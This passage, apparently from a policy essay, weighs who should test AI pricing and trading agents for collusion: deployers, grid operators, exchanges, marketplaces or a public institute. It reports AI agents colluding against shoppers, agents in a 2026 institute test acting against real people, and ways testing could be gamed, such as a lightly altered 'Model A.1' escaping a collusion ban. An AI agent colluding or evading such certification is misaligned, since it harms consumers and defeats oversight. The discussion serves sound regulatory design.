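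The deployer has to be involved because only it has the complete agent. It should run the simple tests, such as freezing the price feed, and then pass on the agent in the form it will deploy. The deployer should not also choose the simulated rivals where shoppers bear the harm. A chain could improve its result by adding a third seller to the simulated town, which can weaken collusion.

A central tester becomes more attractive as the number of firms grows. Ten rivals would need 45 separate arrangements to test their agents in pairs, but only ten submissions to a central tester. Fifty firms would need 1,225 arrangements or 50 submissions.

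Grid operators are the strongest candidates to run tests centrally. They already collect sealed models of power plants, and they have to deal with any blackout that a test fails to predict. Exchanges also have the necessary data and authority, but most earn fees from trading and may be reluctant to turn away a customer who trades heavily. Online marketplaces can contribute to the harm themselves. In Affonso's simulation, the harm to shoppers came partly from the platform's own ranking, and a test designed by the platform might well leave that ranking out.

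That leaves a public institute to run the tests where a market has no operator, as in the town with two supermarkets, or where the operator has a stake in the result. An institute could use the same hidden scenarios for every company. Its independence would need protection. Idowu and colleagues note that regulators who work with the same industry for years can come to share its outlook, which some agencies counter by rotating their staff. Public testers also make mistakes. In July 2026, agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests acted against real people and organisations.

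Any tester would also have to decide when a changed agent counts as a new one. Idowu and colleagues imagine a developer whose "Model A" has been banned for collusion and who then releases "Model A.1" with 1% of its parameters altered. A.1 would escape the ban if the tester treated it as a new agent. But if altered versions counted as the same agent, a certificate for the original would also cover a version that colluded because of the alteration. The safer rule is to extend penalties to altered versions but retest those versions before certifying them.
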